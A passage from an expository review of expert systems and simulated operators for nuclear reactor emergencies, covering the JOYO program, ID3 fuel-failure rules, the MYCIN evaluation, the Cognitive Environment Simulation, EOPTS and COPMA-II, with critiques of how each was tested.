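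The thinking model represents these findings as a loop. The operator gathers information, forms a hypothesis and compares it with the latest plant state. If the two fit, the operator makes the hypothesis more detailed; otherwise, the operator forms a new one. Depending on the urgency of the situation and their own confidence, the operator may then collect more information, operate some equipment to test the hypothesis, or act on it as it stands. If the emergency is growing too fast for this, the operator skips the diagnosis and tries to restore whichever goals are failing. Nelson had given REACTOR a similar fallback, but Miki and colleagues presented theirs as a description of what people do.

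### The emergency program

Miki and colleagues then built a program for the emergency branch of the model. They intended it to take the operator's place in preventing a trip and keeping the plant safe, so it went beyond decision support.

The program's main knowledge base is an operation goal network, a hierarchy with general goals at the top and particular pieces of equipment at the bottom. At regular intervals the program calculates how well the plant is meeting each general goal. For the goal of removing heat, for example, it multiplies the sodium flow through a heat exchanger by the difference in heat content between the sodium entering and the sodium leaving. It then compares the result with its normal value:

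*x = (current value − normal value) / normal value*

A function *f(x)* converts this deviation to a scale from −1 to 1. It is zero inside a dead band, where deviations are too small to matter, and reaches −1 or 1 at the limits where the reactor would trip. The degree of attainment, *DA*, is then

*DA = 1 − |f(x)|*

Suppose, with invented limits, that heat removal is 10 per cent below normal, the dead band extends to 2 per cent either side of normal, the trip limit is 22 per cent, and *f* is a straight line between them. Then:

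*x = (90 − 100) / 100 = −0.10*

*|f(x)| = (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.22 − 0.02) = 0.4*

*DA = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6*

The plant is meeting this goal to a degree of 0.6, where 1 is normal and 0 is the point of tripping. The program calculates urgency from this value (*DA*), how fast it is changing, how important the goal is and how sensitive the goal is to disturbances. It combines these by fuzzy reasoning, in which a statement such as "attainment is low" can be partly true.

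If the program has to act, it searches the network for a remedy. An AND link means that a goal needs everything below it to be normal, so the program looks only under the items that are abnormal. An OR link means that the items below are alternatives, so the program considers every one that is available and ranks them. A small invented network shows both:

```
reactor power under control: ABNORMAL
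  AND
  |-- control rods in position: normal            skip
  |-- heat removal: abnormal (DA = 0.6)           search below
        OR
        |-- open air vanes on cooler A: available   first choice
        |-- open air vanes on cooler B: available   second choice
        |-- start standby fan: out of service       skip
```

The last decision is how far to move the equipment. The program projects the recent trend of each abnormal reading, adds the expected effect of each action, and looks for a combination that keeps every reading within its limits. Suppose that heat removal is on course to be 20 per cent low in a minute, the limit is 15 per cent, and opening the vanes by one step recovers 4 percentage points. One step would still leave heat removal 16 per cent low, so two are needed, bringing it to 12 per cent low. If no amount works, the program tries another combination of actions, and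 if the emergency is growing too fast, it decides when to trip the reactor.

The trial system ran on a Sun-4 workstation. Its network had 25 nodes, with ten functions for evaluating the plant's state, 50 for judging urgency and 50 for predicting the effects of actions. The only test result Miki and colleagues report is that the system could decide on emergency operations in real time. They concluded that their method was very effective for building systems that could replace the operator, but the trial shows only that the program was fast enough. The trial did not include a comparison of the program's decisions with those of the people it was supposed to copy, or with any others.

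### How much of the operator got through

The simulator sessions showed people reasoning by hypothesis, but the trial program does not use hypotheses. Miki and colleagues left the other parts of the model for later work. They built the goal network from the operation manual and data on the plant's structure, and based the rules for ranking alternatives on the manual and know-how. The people in the simulator therefore contributed mainly the program's outline, and much of its content came from documents.

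One gap in the program is that its formula for attainment uses sensor readings without checking them, even though the researchers had required the operator and supervisor to work out that some sensors had failed. If the sodium flow drops by 10 per cent but the flow meter sticks at its old value, and the difference in heat content stays the same, the program calculates *x* = 0 and *DA* = 1.0, and does nothing.

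The program's predictions may also be wrong, because Miki and colleagues defined the effect of each action for a normal plant at full power, although the program is meant for abnormal conditions. In the example with the vanes, suppose that each step recovers only 2 points under the actual conditions. The program would still choose two steps and predict that heat removal would settle at 12 per cent low, but heat removal would reach 16 per cent low and cross the limit.

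The sample was also very small. Miki and colleagues wanted a universal model of an operator's thinking, but the session they describe involved two people, and they don't say how many sessions or subjects there were in total. If half of all operators had a certain habit, two chosen at random would both have it one time in four, and the researchers could easily mistake it for how operators in general think. They also chose faults that an expert could diagnose, which limited what they could learn about how experts fail. The American designers of the Cognitive Environment Simulation made those failures their main subject.

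More sessions would not capture knowledge that people cannot put into words. An operator who glances at a panel and feels that something is wrong may say only "that's odd". The operator may give a reason in a later interview, but may have worked it out afterwards. *An Overview of AI Methods for in-Core Fuel Management* quotes a common argument for if-then rules, that they are close to the way people "describe their own problem-solving techniques", but those descriptions may leave out much of what people do.

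Even a rule that an expert states clearly can be incomplete. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, argues that developers should also make structural, strategic and support knowledge explicit. Roughly, these are how the facts in the rules relate to one another, the order in which to pursue the possibilities, and why each rule is true. The JOYO network does well on the first two, since anyone can read its hierarchy and search order, but it lacks the reasons for its rules. An engineer who modifies cooler A may therefore not realise that favouring it in the program no longer makes sense.

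Deep knowledge might supply the reasons, but models based on it are hard to turn into a practical system. Fujita, Tohyama and colleagues (1991) discussed this difficulty while developing an operator support system for Japanese pressurised water reactors, and chose a hierarchy of plant abnormalities instead.

Experts are often better at criticising an answer than at explaining how they would reach one. Nissan, Siegelmann and colleagues (1997) describe FUELCON, a program that proposes arrangements of fuel in a reactor core. CLEO took the desired arrangement as given, whereas FUELCON helps to design it. Ordinary users run the program to get a reasonably good arrangement. The expert runs it to test rules of thumb and discover new ones, then revises the rules by hand based on the results. This draws out knowledge that an interview might miss, but the revised rules reflect what the expert believes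 after working with the program, so FUELCON is less clearly a copy of the expert's judgement.

### Rules from examples

Developers can also derive rules from past cases, which avoids much of the interviewing. *Comparison of Two Inductive Learning Methods* (Reifman and Lee, 1992) traces the first nuclear use of ID3, an algorithm that derives rules from cases, to CRAW, the "Clone of Rawlins". CRAW therefore apparently got its rules from worked examples. The paper cites a 1985 report on CRAW by B. D. Zimmerman and J. A. Rawlins, the expert it was named after.

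Reifman and Lee applied ID3 to 43 fuel failures at EBR-II between May 1986 and December 1990. Each case had seven recorded features, such as the pattern in which gas escaped from the fuel, and belonged to one of eight types of failure. ID3 looks for the feature that best separates the types. It measures the remaining mixture by entropy, which is zero when every group contains only one type:

*S = −Σᵢ p(i) Σₖ p(k|i) ln p(k|i)*

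Here *p(i)* is the share of cases with value *i* of the feature, and *p(k|i)* is the share of those cases that belong to failure type *k*. The 43 cases start with an entropy of 1.85. Sorting them by the pattern of gas release reduces it to 0.79:

| Gas release | Cases | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| erratic | 21 | 10 of one type, 7 of another, 4 of a third |
| sharp | 13 | 11 weld failures in metal fuel, 2 of another type |
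| gradual | 5 | 4 of one type, 1 weld failure in metal fuel |
| in a burp | 4 | 2 of one type, 1 each of two others |

ID3 then repeats the procedure within each group until every group contains a single type. In the group with a sharp release, one more question is enough. If the largest spike of a certain form of xenon is below 10, the failure is in a weld of metal fuel. The complete tree gives 12 such rules.

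Five of these 12 rules are each based on a single failure. Reifman and Lee compared ID3 with another program, Rg, which produced seven rules and none for the failure type that had occurred only once. Rg also gave more conservative probabilities, because it added one imaginary case of each of the eight types before calculating them. Its rule for weld failures fitted 11 cases out of 11, but it gave the diagnosis a probability of only (11 + 1) / (11 + 8), or 0.63.

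Neither program was tested on failures outside the examples used to build it. Reifman and Lee suggested such a test for when more data became available, and warned that rules made this way cannot identify a type of failure missing from the examples. People also have to choose the features in advance. If Rawlins relied on a sign that nobody recorded, neither algorithm could find it.

### What counts as correct

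Rule induction also needs the right answer for every example. With failed fuel, staff can remove a pin and examine it, so the answer doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. Many expert systems handle decisions that can't be checked this way. MYCIN's developers faced this problem when they evaluated its advice on antibiotics, and *The Problem of Evaluation* describes what they did.

MYCIN's developers decided to count its advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. They did this because a patient can die after the best available treatment or recover despite a poor one, and the laboratory may eventually find a rare organism that no reasonable doctor would have suspected. In each of the first two evaluations, experts approved of about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice, which disappointed the developers. But the experts knew they were judging a computer,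 and nobody had measured how a human specialist would have scored.

A third evaluation dealt with both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment that the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. The results for some of the prescribers were as follows:

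| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN received more approval than any of the people, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. But the two columns rank the specialists differently. The specialist the judges rated highest missed an organism in one case, while the one they rated lowest missed none. Ten cases are too few to say which of the two was the better doctor. Missing no organisms isn't enough to show that a doctor prescribes well, because a doctor can achieve that by prescribing too much. The physicians who treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases,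 and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

The judges also disagreed with one another, and any two gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59 per cent of the time. Two judges approving prescriptions at random, at the panel's overall rate of 53.5 per cent, would have agreed about half the time. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four judges had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no program could have satisfied all eight. Yu and colleagues had deliberately picked hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones, but hard cases are where a user most needs advice.

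Developers who build a program from several experts have to settle such disputes, and those who copy only one expert settle them in advance by choosing that person. Disagreements over numbers may matter less. When Clancey and Cooper, two of MYCIN's developers, varied the certainty factors over a wide range, the program's decisions hardly changed. The content and structure of the rules mattered more. The dispute over penicillin, however, was about what to do, so better numbers would not have resolved it.

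For some reactor decisions, there is a better standard than agreement. If two operators disagree about how to respond to a loss of heat removal, researchers can try both responses on a simulator and see which keeps the plant further from its limits. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, but not on either operator's reputation. JAEA's *Plant operations aboard nuclear ships require quick judgment* describes a broadly similar comparison for the nuclear ship *Mutsu*. It reports that researchers compared automatic start-up with manual operation, and that the automatic system stayed within all operating limits. Miki and colleagues could have used the JOYO simulator to run the same emergencies with their program and with human crews, and counted how often each avoided a trip.

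## Simulating an operator who can be wrong: the Cognitive Environment Simulation

The Cognitive Environment Simulation is a program that follows a simulated reactor accident and works out what an operator would try to do, even when that is wrong. The NRC sponsored it to learn how operators make mistakes and how much those mistakes add to the risk of an accident. Miki and colleagues, by contrast, modelled an operator's thinking at JOYO so that a program could take the operator's place.

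Woods, Roth and Pople (1987), in *Cognitive Environment Simulation*, distinguish errors of execution from errors of intention. For example, an operator who accidentally closes the wrong valve makes an error of execution, while one who closes the intended valve because of a mistaken belief about the plant makes an error of intention. Risk analysts already had methods for estimating errors of execution. Errors of intention can do more damage, because one mistaken belief can lead a crew to turn off several safety systems that engineers designed to fail independently. Woods and colleagues give Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as examples.

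### From medicine to the control room

Pople had earlier developed CADUCEUS, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine that could pursue several explanations of a patient's condition and then look for ways to combine them. Pople and the firm Seer Systems built on its ideas in EAGOL, a commercial program for reasoning about situations with several faults, in which evidence may build up slowly or be hidden by later events. The Cognitive Environment Simulation uses EAGOL with the knowledge a reactor operator might have.

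That knowledge consists of linked pairs of items, such as a falling pressuriser level and a burst steam generator tube. Each link has two strengths from 1 to 5, one for each direction, because a burst tube lowers the level but a falling level is only weak evidence of a burst tube. In one of the 1987 examples, a falling level suggests a burst tube with strength 2 and a break into the containment with strength 3, so the program considers the break first and, if it is short of time, may never consider the burst tube. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, these strengths also determine which idea the program considers first.

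The simulation has four main parts. Three of them are "analysts", which are small processes inside the program, not people:

- The virtual display board lists the readings that an operator could see. Designers can make a reading so inconspicuous that the program finds it only by looking for it.
- Behaviour analysts each track one reading and compare it with what the known causes should produce.
- Situation analysts look for an explanation when a reading doesn't match.
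- Response plan analysts retrieve stored responses and check whether the plant reacts as expected.

An abnormal reading can be expected. The water level in the steam generators always drops after a trip, so the program doesn't need to explain a low reading at that point, but it does need to explain a level that fails to drop.

### Two explanations for a falling level

One of the 1987 samples starts just after a trip. The charging pump is sending water to the primary system, some of which goes to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. The line to pump D's seals has broken. Woods and colleagues describe their samples as idealised versions of what the program did.

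The pressuriser level is 19 per cent and falling, although its target is 25 per cent. According to the program's information, slightly more water is entering the primary system than leaving it, so the level should be rising. A situation analyst first considers the explanation with the strongest association, a break that lets coolant out of the primary system into the containment. It checks three other readings and finds that containment pressure and radiation are rising, as a break would cause, but primary pressure isn't falling.

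After 200 seconds, primary pressure is still steady. The situation analyst keeps its explanation and concludes that the charging pump is making up for most of the leak, which is reasonable on the evidence it has examined.

Meanwhile, a behaviour analyst has detected an unexplained rise in the flow to pump D's seals, and this starts a second situation analyst. It finds that all the charging water is going to those seals, and that pressure in the charging line is lower than in the primary system. Water can't flow into the primary system against a higher pressure, so the charging pump isn't making up for anything. The two explanations compare as follows:

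| Finding | Break in the primary system | Break in the seal line |
|---|---|---|
| Level falling slowly | Charging water replaces most of the leak | No charging water arrives, and 12 gallons a minute leave through the pump seals |
| Primary pressure steady | Charging water keeps it up | Little water is leaving |
| Pressure and radiation rising in containment | Coolant is escaping there | Water is escaping from the broken line |
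| All charging flow going to pump D's seals | Unexplained | The line is open at the break |
| Charging pressure below primary pressure | Unexplained | The break has relieved it |

The two analysts share their results, and the program accepts the seal-line break because that break explains everything. A response plan analyst then recommends isolating the broken line.

Woods and colleagues make the program fixate on the wrong explanation by stopping changes in the charging and seal readings from attracting its attention. The second analyst then never starts, and the program keeps attributing the incident to a break in the primary system. They gave the same incident to three people in an unpublished study, and one of them also pursued this explanation for a while. The program can fixate without faulty logic because the first analyst can explain every reading it has checked and so has no reason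 to check others.

### Turning one operator into another

Woods and colleagues call the adjustable parts of the program performance adjustment factors. They include the width of its attention, how easily a new finding interrupts it, and how good an explanation must be before it acts. Some combinations produce recognisable types:

| Type | Behaviour | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Vagabond | Drops each problem when the next appears | Every new finding interrupts |
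| Hamlet | Considers possibilities for too long before acting | Poor standard for accepting an explanation |
| Garden path | Keeps to one explanation despite contrary evidence | Follows one view; little interrupts it |
| Inspector Plodder | Reaches good answers slowly | Narrow attention, few interruptions, good standards |
| Expert Focuser | Finds the important readings and revises easily | Wide attention, frequent interruptions, good standards |

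New findings easily interrupt both the Vagabond and the Expert Focuser, but the Expert Focuser is better at choosing what to do next. Training operators to be more alert to new evidence could therefore make some of them perform worse unless they also learned when to ignore it.

Another setting controls how many explanations the program pursues at once. Suppose one fault would explain findings A and B, and a different fault would explain B and C. On the most thorough setting, the program keeps both possibilities open and looks for more evidence. On a setting biased towards a single explanation, it accepts the first fault for A and B, then looks for something else to explain C without rechecking its explanation of B. This saves effort and usually works, but it makes the first explanation hard to replace.

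The program can also represent a crew. The user divides the readings between operators, so one part of the program has to request information from another. In a simulator study from 1982, a reactor operator puzzled for several minutes over falling pressure before asking a colleague, "do you see anything funny about the steam generators?" The colleague then checked their own panel, which had been showing clear evidence of a burst tube all along.

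It is harder to decide which settings represent stress, fatigue or a poorly organised team. The user has to assume how stress affects thinking, for example that it narrows attention, and then choose settings that have that effect. The program can work out what follows from the assumption but can't test whether it is true.

### Three runs and nine crews

In 1987 a panel of five specialists praised the work but considered both the program and the method for using it "green" and untested. They recommended trying the program on accidents for which records of human performance already existed. Woods, Pople and Roth (1990) report the results in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*. They connected the program to a detailed plant simulator, which sent it 188 readings every ten seconds. A person carried out the actions the program chose.

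All three runs involved a burst steam generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant into the steam system. In the first, a radiation alarm worked normally and the program identified the fault within two minutes. In the second, a power failure disabled the alarm and damaged the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. The program found the seal leak but calculated that it was too small to explain the whole fall in pressuriser level. It kept searching and later found that one steam generator was still filling after its feedwater had stopped.

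The third run used the same plant data, but Woods and colleagues removed one piece of knowledge from the program, that a seal leak can lower the pressuriser level only moderately. The program then attributed everything to the seal leak. Someone had closed the valves that release steam from the steam generators, in case a burst tube had made the steam radioactive. Because the program no longer diagnosed a burst tube, it decided to reopen them all, including the one on the damaged generator. That could have released radioactive steam into the atmosphere.

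Woods and colleagues compared these runs with nine crews. Six experienced crews had dealt with the power failure and burst tube in 1982, and three pairs of instructors later faced a version that also included a seal leak.

| Burst tube | Crews' time to diagnosis | Program's time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation alarm working | about 1 minute on average | within 2 minutes of the burst |
| No alarm | 4.5 to 20 minutes | not run |
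| No alarm, seal leak | 13, 17 and 18 minutes after the trip | just under 7 minutes after the trip; no diagnosis with the missing knowledge |

The accident that was harder for the crews was also harder for the program. The timing matched less closely than Woods and colleagues suggest when they say that the program's performance "closely paralleled" that of human operators. With full knowledge, the program was about twice as fast as the quickest instructors on a similar accident. The record of the third run ends nine minutes after the trip, by which time none of the instructors had found the burst tube. That run was meant to illustrate a lasting misdiagnosis by a highly inexperienced operator. The crews provide no example of this, since none was highly inexperienced and all nine eventually found the tube.

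The program also searched differently from the crews, who typically checked for an open relief valve, an active pressuriser spray, excessive cooling and signs of a leak into the containment. It had information on few faults besides breaks in the primary system, so it identified a break early as the only possible explanation and couldn't spend time on the alternatives that crews considered.

The runs were also not an independent test. The original program registered only whether a reading was rising or falling. Woods and colleagues had to extend it to distinguish fast changes from slow ones before it could handle these accidents, and they already knew how crews had performed. The runs are good evidence that a small gap in knowledge can lead, through sensible steps, to a dangerous decision, but only weak evidence that the program can predict what a particular crew will do.

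### Putting a number on a wrong intention

Woods and colleagues designed the Cognitive Reliability Assessment Technique (CREATE) to feed the simulation's results into probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it.

A CREATE analysis starts with an ordinary accident and adds complications, such as a failed sensor, a second fault or missing evidence. Analysts run the simulation on each version with different operator settings and look for wrong intentions. They then add the resulting actions to the plant's fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into larger ones. This can raise new physical questions. For example, a late diagnosis of a burst tube may let water into the steam pipes, so engineers need to know whether the pipes would hold.

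To estimate how likely a wrong intention is, CREATE assumes that almost anyone in the simulated situation, with the simulated knowledge and limits, would do what the program does:

*P(wrong intention) ≈ P(the difficult situation arises) × P(the crew has those limits)*

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of burst tubes occur without a radiation alarm. Four of the nine crews recognised the burst only when they saw a steam generator filling with little or no feedwater. The estimated chance that a burst tube is diagnosed this late is then 0.02 × 4/9, or about one in 110. With only nine crews, the results are consistent with a true share of late crews anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent, which puts the chance between roughly one in 360 and one in 60.

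In 1988, Woods and colleagues tried out CREATE with three specialists in human reliability. The simulation runs weren't ready, so the group used hypothetical results. The specialists thought the method provided information they couldn't get in other ways. The simulation identified which shares of crews to count but didn't supply the numbers, so Woods and colleagues suggested taking them from simulator trials, plant staff or expert opinion.

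### When the procedures run out

Westinghouse and the NRC later studied crews directly. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, asked whether operators still have to diagnose a fault when they have detailed emergency procedures. Up to 11 crews at each of two plants faced two emergencies on training simulators, giving 38 cases. The researchers filmed the crews and studied partial transcripts for signs of reasoning that the procedures didn't supply.

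In one emergency, coolant leaked from the primary system into the residual heat removal system, which cools the core after shutdown. In the first of two versions, the procedure included an instruction to find and isolate the leak but no steps for doing so. Most crews searched for it using plant diagrams and alarm printouts. In the second version, a suitable procedure existed, but crews couldn't always reach it by following the transitions from the procedure they were in. It also didn't cover a second leak into another cooling system.

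Crews also had to keep moving through the main procedures to cool the plant and reduce its pressure. Some realised they were in an unproductive loop and found a quicker route. They were reasoning about the procedures as well as the plant, asking what each procedure was for and whether it would achieve those goals in time.

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their feedwater, so they could no longer remove heat properly, and a relief valve on the pressuriser was leaking. The crew's efforts to restore cooling also lowered primary pressure, which hid the leak. Most crews worked out that the cooling couldn't account for the whole drop in pressure. The procedures didn't help them make this inference, which is the kind the Cognitive Environment Simulation made about the seal leak.

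Crews did less well when the procedures left a decision to them. A caution allowed them to start emergency injection if conditions "degraded". Injection would help with the leak but might delay the recovery of the steam generators. Most crews didn't recognise that they had a choice, and few showed signs of weighing the two goals. Most let conditions worsen until a more explicit criterion was met.

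A program that only follows procedures would have had trouble with most of these cases. It could repeat the instruction to find a leak but couldn't find the leak itself. Developers could easily make it report that it had passed the same step three times, but it would need information about the purpose of each procedure to choose a better route. When deciding about injection, however, most crews behaved much like such a program. A reminder that they had a choice, with the advantages and disadvantages of each option, might have helped them more than another instruction.

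In each version of the emergencies, at least one crew, or roughly 10 per cent of the crews, had difficulty identifying the problem and responding properly. This shows that crews with the same procedures and similar training can reach different conclusions about the same plant. The 10 per cent figure isn't an error rate for emergencies in general, because Roth and colleagues chose unusually demanding accidents.

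### Learning about operators from data

Researchers continued to build simulated crews. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009), for example, modelled crews in a dynamic simulation of an accident. More recent work uses learned models to estimate an operator's state of mind.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), Chen, Jia and colleagues model situation awareness, which is how well operators perceive the plant's condition, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. They identified 11 influences on it, including training and stress, from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. They also used measurements from simulator trials, such as skin conductance and pupil changes.

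Their first model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each state depends on other factors and on the previous moment:

*P(X₀, …, X_T) = P(X₀) × P(X₁ | X₀) × … × P(X_T | X_(T−1))*

Here *X* stands for all the variables at a given time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator with good awareness has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for the next minute, and one with poor awareness has a 30 per cent chance of recovering it. An operator who starts with good awareness then has a 90 per cent chance of having it after three minutes. If stress changes the two figures to 85 and 20 per cent, that chance falls to 69 per cent.

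The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. But an operator who has settled on a wrong explanation may interpret new evidence differently from one who is uncertain, even if both have "poor awareness". A network can represent this difference only if its variables include the explanation the operator has accepted. The Cognitive Environment Simulation was built around the operator's explanation of events.

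Chen and colleagues' second model is a neural network that predicts operators' scores on a questionnaire about their own situation awareness. In simulator trials of a burst steam generator tube, its predictions differed from the reported scores by an average of 13.8 per cent, or nearly three points on a score of 20. Whether this is good depends on how much operators differ. If most scores lie within 14 per cent of the average, predicting the average every time could work as well. Chen and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between predicted and reported scores, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

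The choice of training target is a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues criticise questionnaires of this type as subjective and retrospective, yet their neural network is trained to predict the answers to one. An operator who is confidently following the wrong explanation may report excellent awareness, and a model that predicts that score perfectly will then overestimate the operator's awareness. Event reports have a different limitation. They cover occasions when something went wrong enough to report, so on their own they can't show how often crews with the same stress or training coped.

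### Standing in for a crew

Simulated operators appeal to anyone paying for simulator tests because a program can be run on hundreds of versions of an accident, while human operators would tire and learn what to expect. In 1987 Woods and colleagues suggested using their simulation to examine a rule at some plants that operators should do no more than monitor automatic systems for the first five minutes after a trip, to avoid hasty diagnoses. They also proposed using it to screen new displays and decision aids, so that developers would build and test only the promising ones. They wrote that its results would complement data from people but not replace them.

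If the Cognitive Environment Simulation produces a wrong decision, the result is useful even if its model of human thinking is crude, because engineers can test a crew on the same accident and see what happens. If it produces none, they learn much less, because the user may have left out the gap in knowledge, distraction or misunderstanding that would cause a real crew to fail.

Used as a filter, the simulation can also reject the wrong things. Someone using it to assess the Idaho response tree would have had to decide in advance how easily operators would notice the advice and how much attention it would take to read. These were among the things that researchers needed real operators to find out in the 1983 experiment. With optimistic settings, the tree would probably have looked helpful.

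A stricter test of a simulated operator would reverse the order used in 1990. Researchers would choose the program's settings from interviews and training records, write down its predictions, and only then put the crews in the simulator. They could count how many of the crews' wrong diagnoses the program had predicted, and how many wrong diagnoses it had predicted that no crew made.

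## Emergency procedures turned into rules: EPRI's tracking system and its successors

The Emergency Operating Procedures Tracking System (EOPTS) is an expert system whose rules come from an approved document. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) developed it with General Electric and Taiwan Power for Kuosheng, a boiling water reactor plant in Taiwan. Groups of reactor owners had already agreed on emergency guidelines, which individual plants used to write their own step-by-step procedures, so the programmers did not have to interview operators or choose between specialists who disagreed.

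A reviewer can compare rules based on a written procedure with the procedure itself, line by line, which nobody could do with rules based on the judgement of the operators at JOYO. But a written procedure leaves some things to the reader's judgement, and whoever writes the rules has to decide how to handle them.

### From a written step to a rule

The test for reducing emergency cooling in the 1984 procedure *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* shows how the translation works. That procedure is for a pressurised water reactor, but the method is the same for other types. With invented limits, the test becomes this rule:

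```
IF    coolant is at least 20 °C below its boiling point
AND   at least one steam generator can carry heat away
AND   primary pressure is no lower than 5 minutes ago
AND   pressuriser level is at least 10 per cent
THEN  recommend: reduce emergency cooling
```

The temperature and level conditions compare a reading with a number, which the procedure can supply. The pressure condition is only that pressure is "stable or rising". The programmer has to turn that into arithmetic, and here chose to compare the current reading with the one from five minutes earlier.

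In 1989 Uhrig described EOPTS as having about 250 rules, which the computer could evaluate in less than a second. A later version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and 380 inputs, updated every eight seconds, according to EPRI's report on verifying the system. At that pace, the invented rule might produce the following results, with the first two conditions true throughout:

| Time | Pressure compared with 5 minutes ago | Pressuriser level | Result |
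|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.02 MPa higher | 9% | no recommendation; level too low |
| 8 s | 0.01 MPa higher | 10% | reduce emergency cooling |
| 16 s | 0.01 MPa lower | 11% | recommendation withdrawn |

The advice lasts eight seconds, although nothing important has changed in the plant. The programmer could stop the flickering by ignoring any drop smaller than 0.05 MPa. But the pressure would then count as "stable" even during a leak that lowered it by almost 0.6 MPa an hour. The procedure does not specify which tolerance to use.

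EOPTS needs no input from the operators. It matches the conditions of its rules to the plant readings, suggests the procedures that seem to apply, and can explain its conclusions. It also tracks the steps the crew has taken, which is useful because a crew may have several procedures open at once and lose its place when moving between them.

Some related programs only help the crew choose a procedure. Uhrig describes one that Du Pont had used for several years at the Savannah River production reactors in South Carolina. It was connected to 235 alarms, recognised patterns among them, and displayed a diagnosis and the procedure to follow. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* reports that a similar aid made diagnosis easier and reduced errors by quickly suggesting likely procedures.

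### Two crews at Kuosheng

In *Testing an expert system*, Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues (1988) measured how control room crews responded to simulated accidents with and without EOPTS. EPRI Journal (1989) gives a preliminary result from the Kuosheng simulator, where one crew used conventional flow charts to respond to four transients and another used EOPTS. The crew with EOPTS had response times 60 to 75 per cent shorter.

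Only one crew used each method, so the trial could not separate the program's effect from the difference between the crews. Crews can differ by just as much. In the 1982 simulator trials, the slowest crew took more than four times as long as the fastest to diagnose a burst tube without a radiation alarm. If the two Kuosheng crews had swapped methods after two transients, the researchers could have seen whether the crew using the program was still faster. The published result also covers only speed, so it does not show whether the crews took the correct steps.

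David Cain, who guided EPRI's early work on nuclear expert systems and was one of Spurgin's co-authors, told EPRI Journal that such systems processed "well-defined logic in a very narrow range of tasks". He put them "somewhere down near the earwig" on a scale of reasoning from a rock to a human being. Following a procedure suits a program of this kind because the people who wrote the procedure have already done most of the reasoning.

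### Checking the rules

Nobody could test every combination of the 380 inputs, but reading all 601 rules against the procedures is feasible. A reviewer who compared the invented rule above with its source would find all four conditions there but not the five-minute figure, which someone would then have to justify.

A correct rule can still produce a wrong result if the kernel, the program that applies the rules, uses an old reading or fires rules in the wrong order. Reading the rules can't reveal such faults, so EPRI's verifiers surveyed existing documents to set up a framework, developed testing tools, and examined both the rule base and the kernel. They found problems in both and worked out how to resolve them.

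EPRI wanted utilities to repeat this work for their own versions of EOPTS, covering many kinds of accidents and operator actions. Each plant has its own procedures, so a rule that is correct at Kuosheng may be wrong elsewhere. EPRI called EOPTS a useful training tool and thought it could help operators in an emergency. In 1989 it was running at Taiwan Power's training facility, and Uhrig also reported tests at the plant.

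### COPMA-II: half the errors, by one definition

The Halden Reactor Project, which had hosted the DISKET trial, began working on computerised procedures in 1985. Its second system, the Computerized Procedure Manual II (COPMA-II), had an editor for entering procedures and an on-line display for following them. The editor stored a step as a condition that sent the user to one instruction if it held and to another if it did not. The display showed completed instructions in yellow, the current one in red and later ones in blue, beside a flow chart of the procedure.

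The NRC sponsored a study that compared COPMA-II with paper procedures, reported in Converse's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995). At North Carolina State University, 16 licensed operators in eight teams of two controlled a one-ninth-scale working model of a pressurised water reactor. The model used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel and Freon in place of water. Each team changed the reactor's power using both kinds of procedure. The team then faced two accidents, a small loss of coolant and a burst steam generator tube, using paper for one and COPMA-II for the other.

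| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors in accidents | about half as many with COPMA-II overall, but a significant difference only for the loss of coolant |
| Average time to begin responding to an accident | 209 seconds with paper, 297 with COPMA-II |
| Time from first response to completion | paper faster for the loss of coolant, COPMA-II faster for the burst tube |
| Mental workload in accidents | no significant difference |
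| Speed and errors when changing power | no significant difference |

Converse considered the reduction in errors the most important finding. But the study counted any departure from the shortest correct sequence of actions as an error. Several operators commented that COPMA-II didn't let them skip ahead and preview later steps, as they could on paper. If looking ahead on paper led them off the prescribed path, the study counted an error even when the departure did no harm. Converse acknowledged this and suggested that looking ahead might be part of skilled performance.

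The design also makes the loss-of-coolant result less certain. Each team faced that accident only once, so the study compared four teams using COPMA-II with four different teams using paper. The teams' performance varied considerably during the accidents, although they had seemed equally capable at the end of training. Converse recommended at least 20 to 30 operators for future studies.

The slower start is easier to interpret than the difference in errors, because measuring time doesn't depend on what counts as an error. Operators complained of a small text window, slow responses and tiny boxes that they had to click several times. Converse doubted that the last two caused the delay, since they should have slowed the rest of the task as well. The operators had only two hours of instruction and practice with COPMA-II, so more training might have removed the delay. It might also have removed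 COPMA-II's advantage in errors, if operators had learned to look ahead as freely as they did on paper.

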